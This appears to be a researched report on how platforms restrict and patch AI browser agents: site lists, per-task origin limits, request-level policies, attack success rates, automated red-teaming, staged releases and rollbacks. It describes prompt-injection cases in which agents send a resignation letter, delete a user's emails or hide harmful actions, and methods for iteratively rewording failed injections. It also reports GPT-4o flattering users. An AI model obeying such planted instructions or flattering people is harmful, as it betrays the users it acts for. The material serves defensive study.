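If a company blocks everything under example.com, it can't reopen help.example.com by adding an Allow rule, because both rules apply and Block takes precedence. But if the company blocks all websites by default, an Allow rule for help.example.com works, because the default applies only to sites that no exception covers.

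An administrator can also set different policies for different groups, and the system checks them from top to bottom. A policy can make the system skip everything below it, including the general rules for the whole workspace. A badly placed policy could therefore exempt one department from a ban meant for everyone.

An administrator's Allow rule lets a member use a site, but the agent may still have to ask the member first. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks by default before using each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Users can also keep their own list of sites that Codex shouldn't use.

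The platform, the administrator and the user can each choose a setting for a site, and the strictest one usually applies. A site can be open, need permission or be blocked, in increasing order of strictness. A user can make the agent more cautious than the administrator requires, but not less, and an administrator can't unblock a site that the platform has blocked.

Anthropic says an administrator's blocklist adds to the categories Claude blocks by default and applies "regardless of other settings". This suggests that an administrator can't use an allowlist to unblock a site that Anthropic blocks, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

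### A request to open a bank's website

Suppose that someone asks Claude in Chrome to check whether their rent payment has gone out. Anthropic doesn't publish its categories for individual banks, so assume that this bank is in category 3, where the agent always has to ask. The user has chosen manual approval. The result depends on the employer's settings:

| Step | Employer has no site lists | Employer allows only approved sites, and the bank isn't one |
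|---|---|---|
| Platform's rule | Always ask | Always ask |
| Administrator's rule | No restriction | Block |
| User's decision | Approves the request | Can't override the block |
| Result | The agent opens the bank's page | The page stays closed |

At the first company, after opening the page, the agent needs permission again before it takes any further action on the site, such as opening the list of recent payments. The user can't avoid these requests by choosing "always allow", because the extension doesn't offer that choice for a category 3 site.

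If Anthropic moved the bank to category 0, the user at the first company could choose "always allow", and the agent would stop asking about ordinary clicks. Nothing would change at the second company. If Anthropic moved the bank to category 1 instead, the page would close for both users, whatever their employers had decided.

The user might then ask the agent to pay the rent. Anthropic's permissions guide lists financial transactions among the actions Claude may not take under any settings, so the agent should refuse even though it has permission to use the site. The guide doesn't explain whether code or the model's training enforces this prohibition. If the prohibition depends on training, the agent might occasionally make the payment anyway.

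According to the guide, Claude doesn't pause to ask about anything in "Skip all approvals" mode. But the guide also lists category 3 websites as needing approval for every action, with no exception for this mode. It doesn't explain which rule applies when someone in this mode opens a category 3 site.

### What a list of websites can't do

A rule for a whole website can't block a hostile comment without blocking the rest of the site. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* notes that any site showing content from other users can carry an attack, and names Reddit, LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia among its examples. A platform could hardly block all of these sites, since many people want their agents to use them.

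Other safeguards have to cover this gap. Anthropic uses one classifier to check incoming content for prompt injections and another to check each action before it runs. These classifiers can respond to a particular comment without blocking the agent from the whole site, but they make mistakes.

Lists are also incomplete, because new websites appear constantly and someone has to find a dangerous one before adding it. An organisation can avoid this problem by allowing only approved sites, but that works better for a company with 20 suppliers than for a person planning a holiday. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that very strict lists produce frequent false alarms.

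Address checks can also block familiar sites. Latent Space's *Why source access failed*, an analysis of pages that AI agents could not open, counted 1,123 failures labelled "URL safety verification failed", or 12.7% of the total. Among the sites named, the most common were GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Latent Space warns against treating the label as evidence of malware and suggests that website owners look for ordinary technical faults, such as a misconfigured redirect.

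Redirects can also change the site in the middle of a task. Many legitimate websites forward visitors elsewhere, for example from a shop to a payment company. If the platform checked only at the start, it would apply the shop's rules to the payment page, so it has to check again when the page changes. Claude's extension checks before each click or keystroke and has a separate permission for moving from one domain to another. In Chrome, Google checks new sites even when the page, rather than the agent, starts the move.

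### Limiting an agent to the sites a task needs

Google has tried to make the rules depend on the task as well as the site. In a design called Agent Origin Sets, Chrome gives the agent a separate list of permitted origins for each session. The agent can only read some of these, but can read and act on others. For example, if the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be able to read the recipe site but click and type only on the supermarket's site.

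A component called a gating function decides which origins are relevant. It doesn't receive the contents of web pages, so a hostile page can't directly cause it to add another origin. The agent's main model can propose a new origin but can't add it without the gating function's approval.

The design can also hide parts of a page from the model. Many pages contain frames from other companies, often with adverts in them, and the model doesn't receive a frame whose origin isn't on the list. An attack hidden in an advert of this kind on the recipe page would never reach the agent. A hostile comment under the recipe still would, because it comes from the same origin as the recipe. But even if the comment fooled the agent, the agent couldn't go to the user's email account, because email has nothing to do with buying food and so its origin wouldn't be on the list.

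These benefits depend on how well the gating function judges relevance. If it is too loose, the agent gets access to sites it doesn't need, and if it is too strict, the agent may be unable to compare prices at a second supermarket. Parker acknowledges that the right balance is hard to find before people start using the system, and gives no error rates. Google's first version was also simpler than the full design, because it tracked only the sites where the agent could act and had no separate list of sites it could only read.

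Trail of Bits, a security company, proposes a stricter limit based on the same-origin policy, the browser rule that restricts one website's access to another's data. Under its proposal, an agent that has loaded content from one origin could send requests only to that origin. Once its conversation contained content from two or more origins, it could send no requests, because nobody could be sure which site had influenced it.

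This rule would be easy to enforce and would prevent many leaks between sites. But it would also block the grocery task, since an agent that had read the recipe couldn't then open the supermarket's website. Google's design allows more useful work but relies on a component that has to judge what the user needs.

### Checking the exact link

OpenAI's index of known public links deals with a narrower danger, that an agent could leak a user's information through the URLs it requests. A URL can include an email address or the title of a private document, and the website that receives the request can record it. A hostile page could try to make an agent request such a URL, perhaps while loading an image in the background.

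OpenAI reasons that an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets if it was already public before the conversation. It therefore uses a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent loads an address automatically, the system checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

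This prevents this kind of leak better than a list of trusted sites does, because a trusted site can have both harmless public addresses and addresses that contain private data. Google Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

The index may be less convenient for personal tasks, because a link to track a parcel or reset a password is often unique to one person. A public crawler shouldn't have found such a link, so it would trigger a warning even when it was legitimate. The check also isn't meant to assess a page's content, so OpenAI relies on its other defences to deal with lies or malicious instructions on public pages.

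### Checking what the agent asks a website to do

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for particular actions on a site, such as allowing an agent to buy something on Amazon only if the total is below $50. Such a rule is difficult to apply to clicks, because a click at the same point on the screen could open a photo on one page and place an order on another. But the browser has to send a request to Amazon's server to place an order, so CELLMATE checks these requests.

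The system needs a file that describes what each kind of request does. The researchers call this an agent sitemap and expect the website's developers to write it. It might list one request as viewing the shopping cart and another as placing an order. Developers, or someone else users trust, also write a set of possible rules for these actions.

When the user gives the agent a task, a language model picks the smallest set of rules that would allow the task. If the user asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for under $50, the model might allow the agent to view and change the cart, and to place an order below that limit. The user reviews the selection and can edit it. A browser extension then checks every request and refuses access to unrelated websites by default.

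CELLMATE's rules can also count requests, for example to allow only one order. Without a count, an agent limited to $50 per order could place two orders of $49 each.

Because the model chooses the rules before the agent opens any page, hostile text on a website can't influence the choice. But the user has to name the website. If someone asks the agent to "purchase a coffee maker" without naming a shop, the system gives it no access.

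Meng and colleagues tested how well three models from 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, chose rules for 209 tasks involving shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites. In every category, each model chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks. The lowest score was GPT-5.1's 34 out of 36 on travel tasks, which is a small sample. On shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, the models got both the rules and the details right 81% to 97% of the time.

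Some of the errors would have stopped the agent from finishing the job, while others gave it more power than it needed. In one case, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, but the model chose a rule for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that rule mentioned a price limit. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and the user can correct them before the task begins.

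The researchers tested enforcement separately on GitLab, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The user's tasks were to comment on a reported problem and to upvote it, so the rules let the agent read and write such reports. The researchers then ran 12 scripts that behaved like an agent fully controlled by an attacker, trying, for example, to delete a project or give the attacker access to it. CELLMATE blocked all 12.

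The result is encouraging because the protection didn't depend on the model resisting the attack. But each script needed at least one action that the rules prohibited, which makes the result less surprising. CELLMATE can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the rules allow. If the agent is allowed to post comments, a successful injection could make it post spam or a harmful link. CELLMATE also doesn't track whether something the agent read on one page influenced what it did next.

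The checks slowed browsing slightly. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds on average without CELLMATE. It took 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with 100 entries in the sitemap, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. Users might not notice the delay, because an agent usually waits much longer for its model to respond.

Getting websites to write the sitemaps is likely to be harder. The researchers wrote one for GitLab by hand that covered 51 functions, and a website would have to update its sitemap whenever it changed how those functions worked. The researchers argue that developers have good reason to do this because it protects their users. That may be true of a bank or a code-hosting service that welcomes agents, but a shop trying to keep agents out has less reason to help them work safely. Administrators or volunteers could write the missing files, much as volunteers maintain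 lists for ad blockers. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent must rely on its existing defences for whatever the file doesn't cover.

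## How quickly can a fix reach every user, and does it work?

Suppose a researcher tells a platform that a certain web page makes its agent forward the user's emails to a stranger. The platform can block the website within minutes, but the same trick might work on other websites. Training the model to resist the trick could protect users everywhere, but it takes much longer and might change how the agent handles harmless tasks.

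| Fix | Time, once the platform knows what to change | What it covers | What it can break | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-list entry | Minutes | One website | Every harmless use of that site | Remove the entry and wait for saved answers to expire |
| New instructions | Hours | All sites, if the model follows them | The quality of unrelated work | Restore the old text |
| Monitor update | About a day for Operator | Attacks similar to known ones | Harmless tasks, through new false alarms | Restore the old monitor |
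| New checkpoint | A day or two to release, after training of unknown length | All sites | Anything the model does | Restore the old checkpoint, which once took OpenAI about a day |

A platform can change an agent's instructions quickly, but they are a weak defence, as Operator's tests showed. They work better as a stopgap while the platform prepares a stronger defence.

The best-documented monitor update is the one for Operator. OpenAI raised the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, from 79% to 99% in one day. This was before Operator's release, so the one-day figure doesn't include the time needed to deliver a fix to users. A monitor can also catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, which causes more false alarms. OpenAI gave no precision figure for the older version, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came about this way.

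A new checkpoint is the slowest fix to make and the riskiest to undo. If the platform restores the old checkpoint because the new one writes bad emails, it also loses any resistance to attacks that the new one had learned. The platform might then have to rely on blocking a domain or using a stricter monitor until it can train a third version.

### How many visits slip through after a block

sshh12 found that Claude's extension saves each domain's category for five minutes, so a block can take up to five minutes to take effect everywhere. If agents visit a hostile page 1,000 times an hour, at most about 83 visits (1,000 × 5/60) can still get through after the block.

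The real number should be lower, because only people whose extension looked up the site shortly before the block can still get in.

The time before the block matters far more than the cache delay after it. At 1,000 visits an hour, agents would visit the page 24,000 times if Anthropic took a day to discover it. Discovering it an hour sooner would prevent 1,000 visits, while cutting the cache time from five minutes to one would prevent at most 67.

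Saved answers can do more damage when OpenAI blocks a site by mistake, because its software keeps a block for 24 hours, as Search Engine Journal reported. A harmless site with the same traffic could still lose up to 24,000 visits after OpenAI corrects the mistake, though again only from people with a saved block.

### How OpenAI trained Atlas against its own attacker

The most detailed public account of a fix to a browser agent's model is OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), from 22 December of that year. OpenAI had discovered a new class of attacks internally and had just released a retrained model and stronger safeguards in response. The process works as a loop:

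1. OpenAI trains a language model to write prompt injections. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever earned a reward, in this case a successful attack.
2. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would react if it came across the text.
3. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses them to work out what went wrong, rewrites the injection and tries again, often several times, before settling on a final version.
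4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. The aim is for the agent to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task.
5. OpenAI releases the new checkpoint to all users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitors, the agent's instructions and other safeguards.

The loop then starts again, with the attacker searching for weaknesses in the updated agent.

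In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email while working, treats the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

An attack like this succeeds only if the agent completes several steps, including finding the email, writing the letter and sending it. Reinforcement learning suits this because it can reward the final result without anyone specifying how to reach it. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

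OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over real attackers because it has access to the agent's private reasoning. That reasoning can show that the agent nearly obeyed but treated one sentence as suspicious, whereas an outsider might see only that the attack failed.

The same loop can start from a real attack. If OpenAI notices criminals using a new technique, it can have the attacker model imitate and vary the technique, then train the agent on the results.

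It is hard to tell how much safer the update made Atlas. OpenAI published no attack success rate (the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants) from before or after the update. It also didn't report how long the fix took from discovery to release. An agent trained against one attacker might still fall for methods that attacker never tried. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

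Anthropic similarly keeps a growing library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards.

### What the companies' success rates measure

Both companies have published success rates for other versions of their agents. The 2025 figures for Claude come from *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic's announcement of the extension's first trial.

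| Test | Attacks | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions | 62% with no defences, 47% with instructions alone | 23% with the final model |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | 23.6% without the new safeguards | 11.2% with them |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Four types of attack specific to browsers | 35.7% without the new safeguards | 0% with them |
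| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% for Opus 4.5 and 3.8% for Opus 5, without added safeguards | 0% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and 0.3% for Fable 5, with probes and the action classifier |

Comparisons within a row are reasonably fair because the attacks stayed the same. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate on its main test. They stopped one attack in which an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene". Claude had deleted the user's emails without asking when these safeguards were not in place.

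But the rows don't form a single trend from 62% down to zero, because the attacks changed between the 2025 and 2026 results. Anthropic switched to harder ones after its newest models scored 0% on the old test, even without probes or classifiers. That is why Opus 4.5's 17.6% in 2026 is higher than the 11.2% from 2025, although Opus 4.5 is newer than the models available for the earlier test.

The companies also count attacks differently. Anthropic calculated its 17.6% and 3.8% rates only from attacks that reached the model. It left out cases where the agent never opened the page or email containing the attack, which happened more often with Opus 4.5 than with the other models. Counting those cases as failed attacks would have lowered the rate. Between November 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic also replaced the model that judges whether an attack worked and began reporting results with the agent's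 extended reasoning switched on.

The August 2025 tests ran Claude in a mode that let it act without asking the user first. Users asked to approve each action might have stopped some of the attacks, but judging by Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers, many would probably have approved the actions anyway.

In the 2026 results, adding the probes available in November 2025 to Opus 4.5 reduced the success rate of attacks collected later from 17.6% to only 16.7%. Replacing the model with Opus 5 reduced the rate far more, even without any probes. Anthropic then eliminated the last few percentage points by adding newer probes and a classifier that checks the agent's actions.

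The results of 0% and 0.3% are impressive, and Anthropic reports that every successful attack in the final test was in a low-severity scenario. But it doesn't give the number of attacks. Zero successes in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, while zero in 10,000 would be much stronger evidence. The 0.3% rate implies at least a few hundred attempts on Fable 5.

### What outside tests found

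Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public competition with support from the British and American governments' AI institutes and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

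Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 3.13% across the scenarios in which an agent operated a computer through screenshots and clicks.

These rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. The participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually know much less. But the rates also include many exploratory attempts by people of varying skill, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average participant. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

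The number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants didn't run out of ideas, even against the strongest models. They eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only one attempt in 200 succeeded.

Opus 4.5 scored 0.5% in the competition and 17.6% in Anthropic's own test. The scores differ because different people wrote the attacks and the testers counted them differently.

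Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on complete agent products. Most outside tests cover a model without the platform's monitors and site rules, so the contest should provide evidence that those tests lack.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Saban, a researcher at Patronus AI and Berkeley, wrote attacks by hand based on descriptions in earlier papers, which had reported success rates of 42% to 98%. None of 140 attempts on multi-step browser tasks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, though with a sample of that size, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

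Saban gives two main reasons for the gap. Many of the high rates came from older models, some of which are no longer available. The original researchers had also often used software to optimise the wording of their attacks, then kept that wording private. In four of the six papers Saban checked, the main target model had been retired and the attack text was unpublished, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

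Saban's study also suggests that Sonnet 4.6's resistance to attacks comes from its training rather than from safety guidance in its instructions. In a small test, attacks still failed when Saban removed all safety guidance from the instructions, and even when the instructions told the model to follow any notices on the page. Saban cites Anthropic figures consistent with this, in which the attack success rate on one browser test fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6.

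However, the protection didn't carry over to coding. When Saban tested the same two models as coding agents and hid instructions in files they load for guidance, the best attacks worked 100% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 79% of the time on GPT-5.4. Retraining a browser agent may therefore not fix a platform's coding agent, even if both use the same checkpoint.

### Attackers who adapt

Once a platform blocks an attack, the attacker can reword it and try again. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. They started with injections that a deployed agent had encountered on live websites.

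Most of these real attacks were weak. When the researchers replayed them unchanged against seven models, the attacks worked on only 0.49% to 4% of tasks. They then let other AI models revise each attack, using feedback on why it had failed, for up to 64 attempts per task. Success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

| Model | Original attacks | After revision | Revised, to change the agent's answer | Revised, to make it take an action |
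|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 against the original attacks but much worse against the revised ones. A test with a fixed set of attacks can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

Repeated attempts probably explain part of the increase. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would still succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 73% of the time. Attempts on the same task aren't really independent, but the share of tasks broken within 64 attempts will still be much higher than the share of single attempts that succeed. Saban also tried an automated attacker, which had no success in 100 attempts, but it was a simple one that added random text to an attack and had only five tries for each combination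 of task and attack.

The researchers tested the models without a platform's safeguards, which is one reason Sonnet 5 can have a 31% failure rate here and 0% in Anthropic's test of the full product. Another reason is that many of the successful attacks only changed the agent's answer, for example by making it give the user false information. An action classifier might not help with those, because the agent doesn't have to take any suspicious action.

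Chen and colleagues also found that in about 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection while acting as an agent, the same model correctly flagged it when asked only to check the page. This supports using a separate monitor, because a model working on a task can miss an attack that it would recognise if detection were its only job.

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect than Chen did. In tests of eight agents on nine simulated websites, an attacker that learned from earlier attempts succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that didn't. The attacker chose from a limited range of plans, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the attacks also added text directly to the user's request, which a hostile website normally can't do.

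Their study also found that agents completed 61.9% of users' tasks without attacks, but only 44.4% when the learning attacker was at work. Attack success rates don't capture this drop, because an agent can resist an attacker's instructions and still fail to do what the user wanted.

Published defences have a poor record against this kind of pressure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 of them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

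### Is 99% a failing grade?

Simon Willison thinks no attack success rate above zero is good enough. When Anthropic announced its 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, he called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). Two months later, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), he argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because if there is a way past the defences, a motivated attacker will eventually find it. Average rates are misleading because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

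Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that OpenAI was prioritising systems to identify and block attack campaigns quickly. Willison partly accepted this, because a central platform can watch for new attacks across all its users, so a successful one should have only a short time to spread. He added that this doesn't help the first victims.

Suppose a criminal sends the same malicious email to 100,000 people whose agents read their inboxes, and the agents resist it 99% of the time. If nobody intervenes, there will be 1,000 victims. If the platform notices the attack after 2,000 agents have read the email and blocks it everywhere, there will be about 20. A quick response to a mass attack can protect users as much as a large improvement in the model.

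A fast fix helps much less if the attacker is after one person, such as a company's finance director. The attack may appear only once, in an email written for that person, and the money may be gone before the platform learns of it. The platform may never learn of it, because the user may not notice that anything happened. In Gray Swan's competition, thousands of successful attacks left no obvious trace in the agent's answer.

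Attackers can also reword an injection to get past a block that is too narrow. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker can often turn a failed injection into a successful one, so the platform has to recognise a family of attacks from the first few examples. OpenAI tries to do this with the Atlas loop, in which its own attacker can generate variants before criminals do.

In the competition, attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the sampled attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, also worked on Opus 4.5. This helps the platforms, because attackers can't perfect an attack on a model they run themselves and expect it to work on the real product. They may have to practise on the product itself, where the platform could notice someone testing one injection after another. Splitting the tests between several accounts would make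 them harder to spot.

Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If one platform discovers such an attack and fixes only its own agent, users of other agents may remain exposed. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models and gives the two government institutes the full set.

Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, questions whether faster fixes address the real problem. He says testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic", and he wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

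Willison's objection is most convincing when a single successful attack would be disastrous, as with an agent that can access a company's bank account. In such cases, a limit the model can't override is better than a quick fix. Willison praises Atlas's logged-out mode for setting such a limit, since an agent that isn't logged in to the user's email can't send anything from it. For low-stakes errands, a small failure rate may be acceptable if attacks are blocked quickly, much as people accept some payment card fraud. But fewer errands are low-stakes than it might seem, because an inbox contains password resets and private messages.

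A safeguard also has to work in the released product. The day after Atlas launched, Willison tried its watch mode, which is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. It didn't activate on GitHub or an online banking site.

### Releasing changes in stages

A platform can limit the damage from a bad release by starting with a small group of users. OpenAI first gave Operator to a limited group so that it could monitor real use closely. Anthropic started Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025 and expanded it to 10,000 on 16 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome release notes* (2025). It opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan in November and to its other paid plans in December. It declared the extension generally available in August 2026.

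A larger test group can reveal rarer problems. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000. If 1,000 testers each give it two tasks a day, the mistake will appear about once every five days. With 10,000 testers, it will appear about twice a day. A very rare problem may stay hidden until nearly everyone has the product.

Staged release is harder to justify for an urgent security fix, because everyone outside the first group stays exposed while the platform waits for results. The platform can block a hostile site for everyone immediately and release the retrained model gradually. If the attack could appear on any site, the platform has to weigh the dangers of the attack against those of a hasty update.

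Platforms also run regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. For an agent, these need to include harmless tasks as well as attacks, because an agent that refused to read any email would pass every test of malicious emails but could not help users with their email.

### When the update is the problem

Even careful testing can miss a fault, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. GPT-4o was working as a chatbot here, but platforms replace an agent's model in much the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

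- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI restored the old version of ChatGPT to free users first and to paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). It made the change gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users had the faulty model for up to five days.

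Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. It had no release test for flattery, and users' approval was a poor substitute because people often like being flattered. One of the changes in the update had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the fault.

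Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the metrics were good. It also planned to add a test phase with volunteers in some cases.

A year later, Anthropic had similar trouble with its agents. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made Claude Code worse and also affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

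| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make the agent faster | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The third change was a short addition to the agent's instructions that set length limits, such as 25 words between actions. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no problems. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and immediately removed the instruction.

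The bug in the second change made the agent forget why it had taken earlier steps. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When a platform can change an agent in many ways at once, each change may be easy to reverse, but the platform first has to work out which one caused a problem.

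Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Changes that might make the agent less capable will now go out gradually, after a waiting period in which problems can surface. A waiting period would have made sense for the limit on message length, but it would leave users exposed if the new instruction were meant to stop an attack already under way.

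## Which websites are restricted, and whose interests decide?

A platform that can block any website for every user has to choose which ones to block. Its reasons fall into four groups, and more than one can apply to the same restriction.

| Reason | Example | Who benefits most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the user | Keeping an agent off bank websites | The user |
| Preventing illegal use | Keeping it off sites with pirated films | Film studios and other outsiders |
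| Obeying a court or a website's demand | Keeping it out of customers' accounts at a shop | The website owner |
| Serving the platform's legal or commercial interests | Avoiding a company that is suing the platform | The platform |

A platform can block a website by adding the same entry to its domain list whatever the reason, so the user gets the same refusal each time. If an agent stops opening a ticket seller's website, criminals may have taken over the site, or the seller may have been offering forged tickets. The seller may also have told the platform to keep its agent away, or the platform may have signed a deal with a rival seller.

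To work out the reason, an outsider needs other evidence, such as what the platform announced at the time and whether it treats similar websites the same way.

### Anthropic and financial websites

When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked the agent from websites in several "high-risk categories", including financial services, adult content and pirated content, and announced the block as one of the pilot's safeguards. With banks blocked, an attacker who took control of the agent through an email couldn't use it to get into the user's bank account, but users couldn't use the agent even to check a balance.

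Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Its current safety page still lists adult and piracy sites as blocked, but Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site. The company hasn't published the date of the change or the reason for it. The change may have taken little technical work, because Anthropic could have moved financial sites to the category for which Claude always asks permission.

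Better defences are the most likely reason Anthropic relaxed the rule, because attacks on the full product almost never worked in its August 2026 tests. But commercial interests would have led Anthropic to the same change, since an agent that can't open a bank's website is less useful to paying customers.

The new rule leaves the decision to the user, who can approve something that Anthropic recommends against. Anthropic forbids Claude to trade stocks or make investments, and strongly advises people not to use the agent to manage their financial accounts. Letting the user decide seems a reasonable compromise for looking up a payment, where the user knows what they want and the agent doesn't need to move any money.

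The restriction on adult sites is harder to explain. These sites are legal in many countries, and Anthropic describes them only as sensitive and high-risk. The published rule is consistent with at least two reasons: Anthropic may be worried about malicious adverts, or it may not want screenshots of the sites in its records.

### A publisher that OpenAI's agents wouldn't open

In the clearest documented case of an apparently mistaken block, OpenAI's agents began refusing in May 2026 to open the websites of an unnamed international newspaper and magazine publisher. An adviser to the publisher wrote the Search Engine Journal article about the case, so the account comes from one side of the dispute, but it includes the test results and parts of OpenAI's replies.

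The author compared the blocked site with others that differed from it in one respect:

- Two direct competitors' sites opened normally in the same session. The agent was therefore working, and OpenAI wasn't blocking news publishers in general.
- A newspaper that used the publisher's technology on a different domain also opened, so the software behind the pages probably wasn't the cause.
- The publisher's main site, subdomains and individual articles all stayed closed. Weeks later, all five addresses the author had tested were still blocked, which suggests a rule for the whole domain.

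The publisher's server logs showed no visits from ChatGPT. If the publisher's own firewall had blocked the agent, it should have left a trace, such as an error code or a request to prove that the visitor was human. The empty log suggests that the agent never sent a request. A security service in front of the website could also have blocked the request before it reached the publisher's server, so the article advises owners to check that service's logs too. But such a block wouldn't explain why the agent's error message attributed the refusal to a "site-safety policy".

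The author also reports that, over 30 days, the site served about 5,000 pages or files to OpenAI's training crawlers, compared with 477,000 to Google's and 564,000 to Anthropic's. This is weaker evidence, because companies crawl websites at different rates for many reasons and OpenAI's crawlers operate separately from the check on its agents. However, it does show that the publisher hadn't blocked OpenAI from the site.

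OpenAI's front-line support staff passed the complaint to specialist teams. They first wrote that the teams would find out whether the domain was restricted on OpenAI's side. OpenAI later wrote that the teams would "review the block and determine whether it's expected". This acknowledged a block, but the support staff either didn't know or didn't disclose whether it was deliberate. The article reports no final decision.

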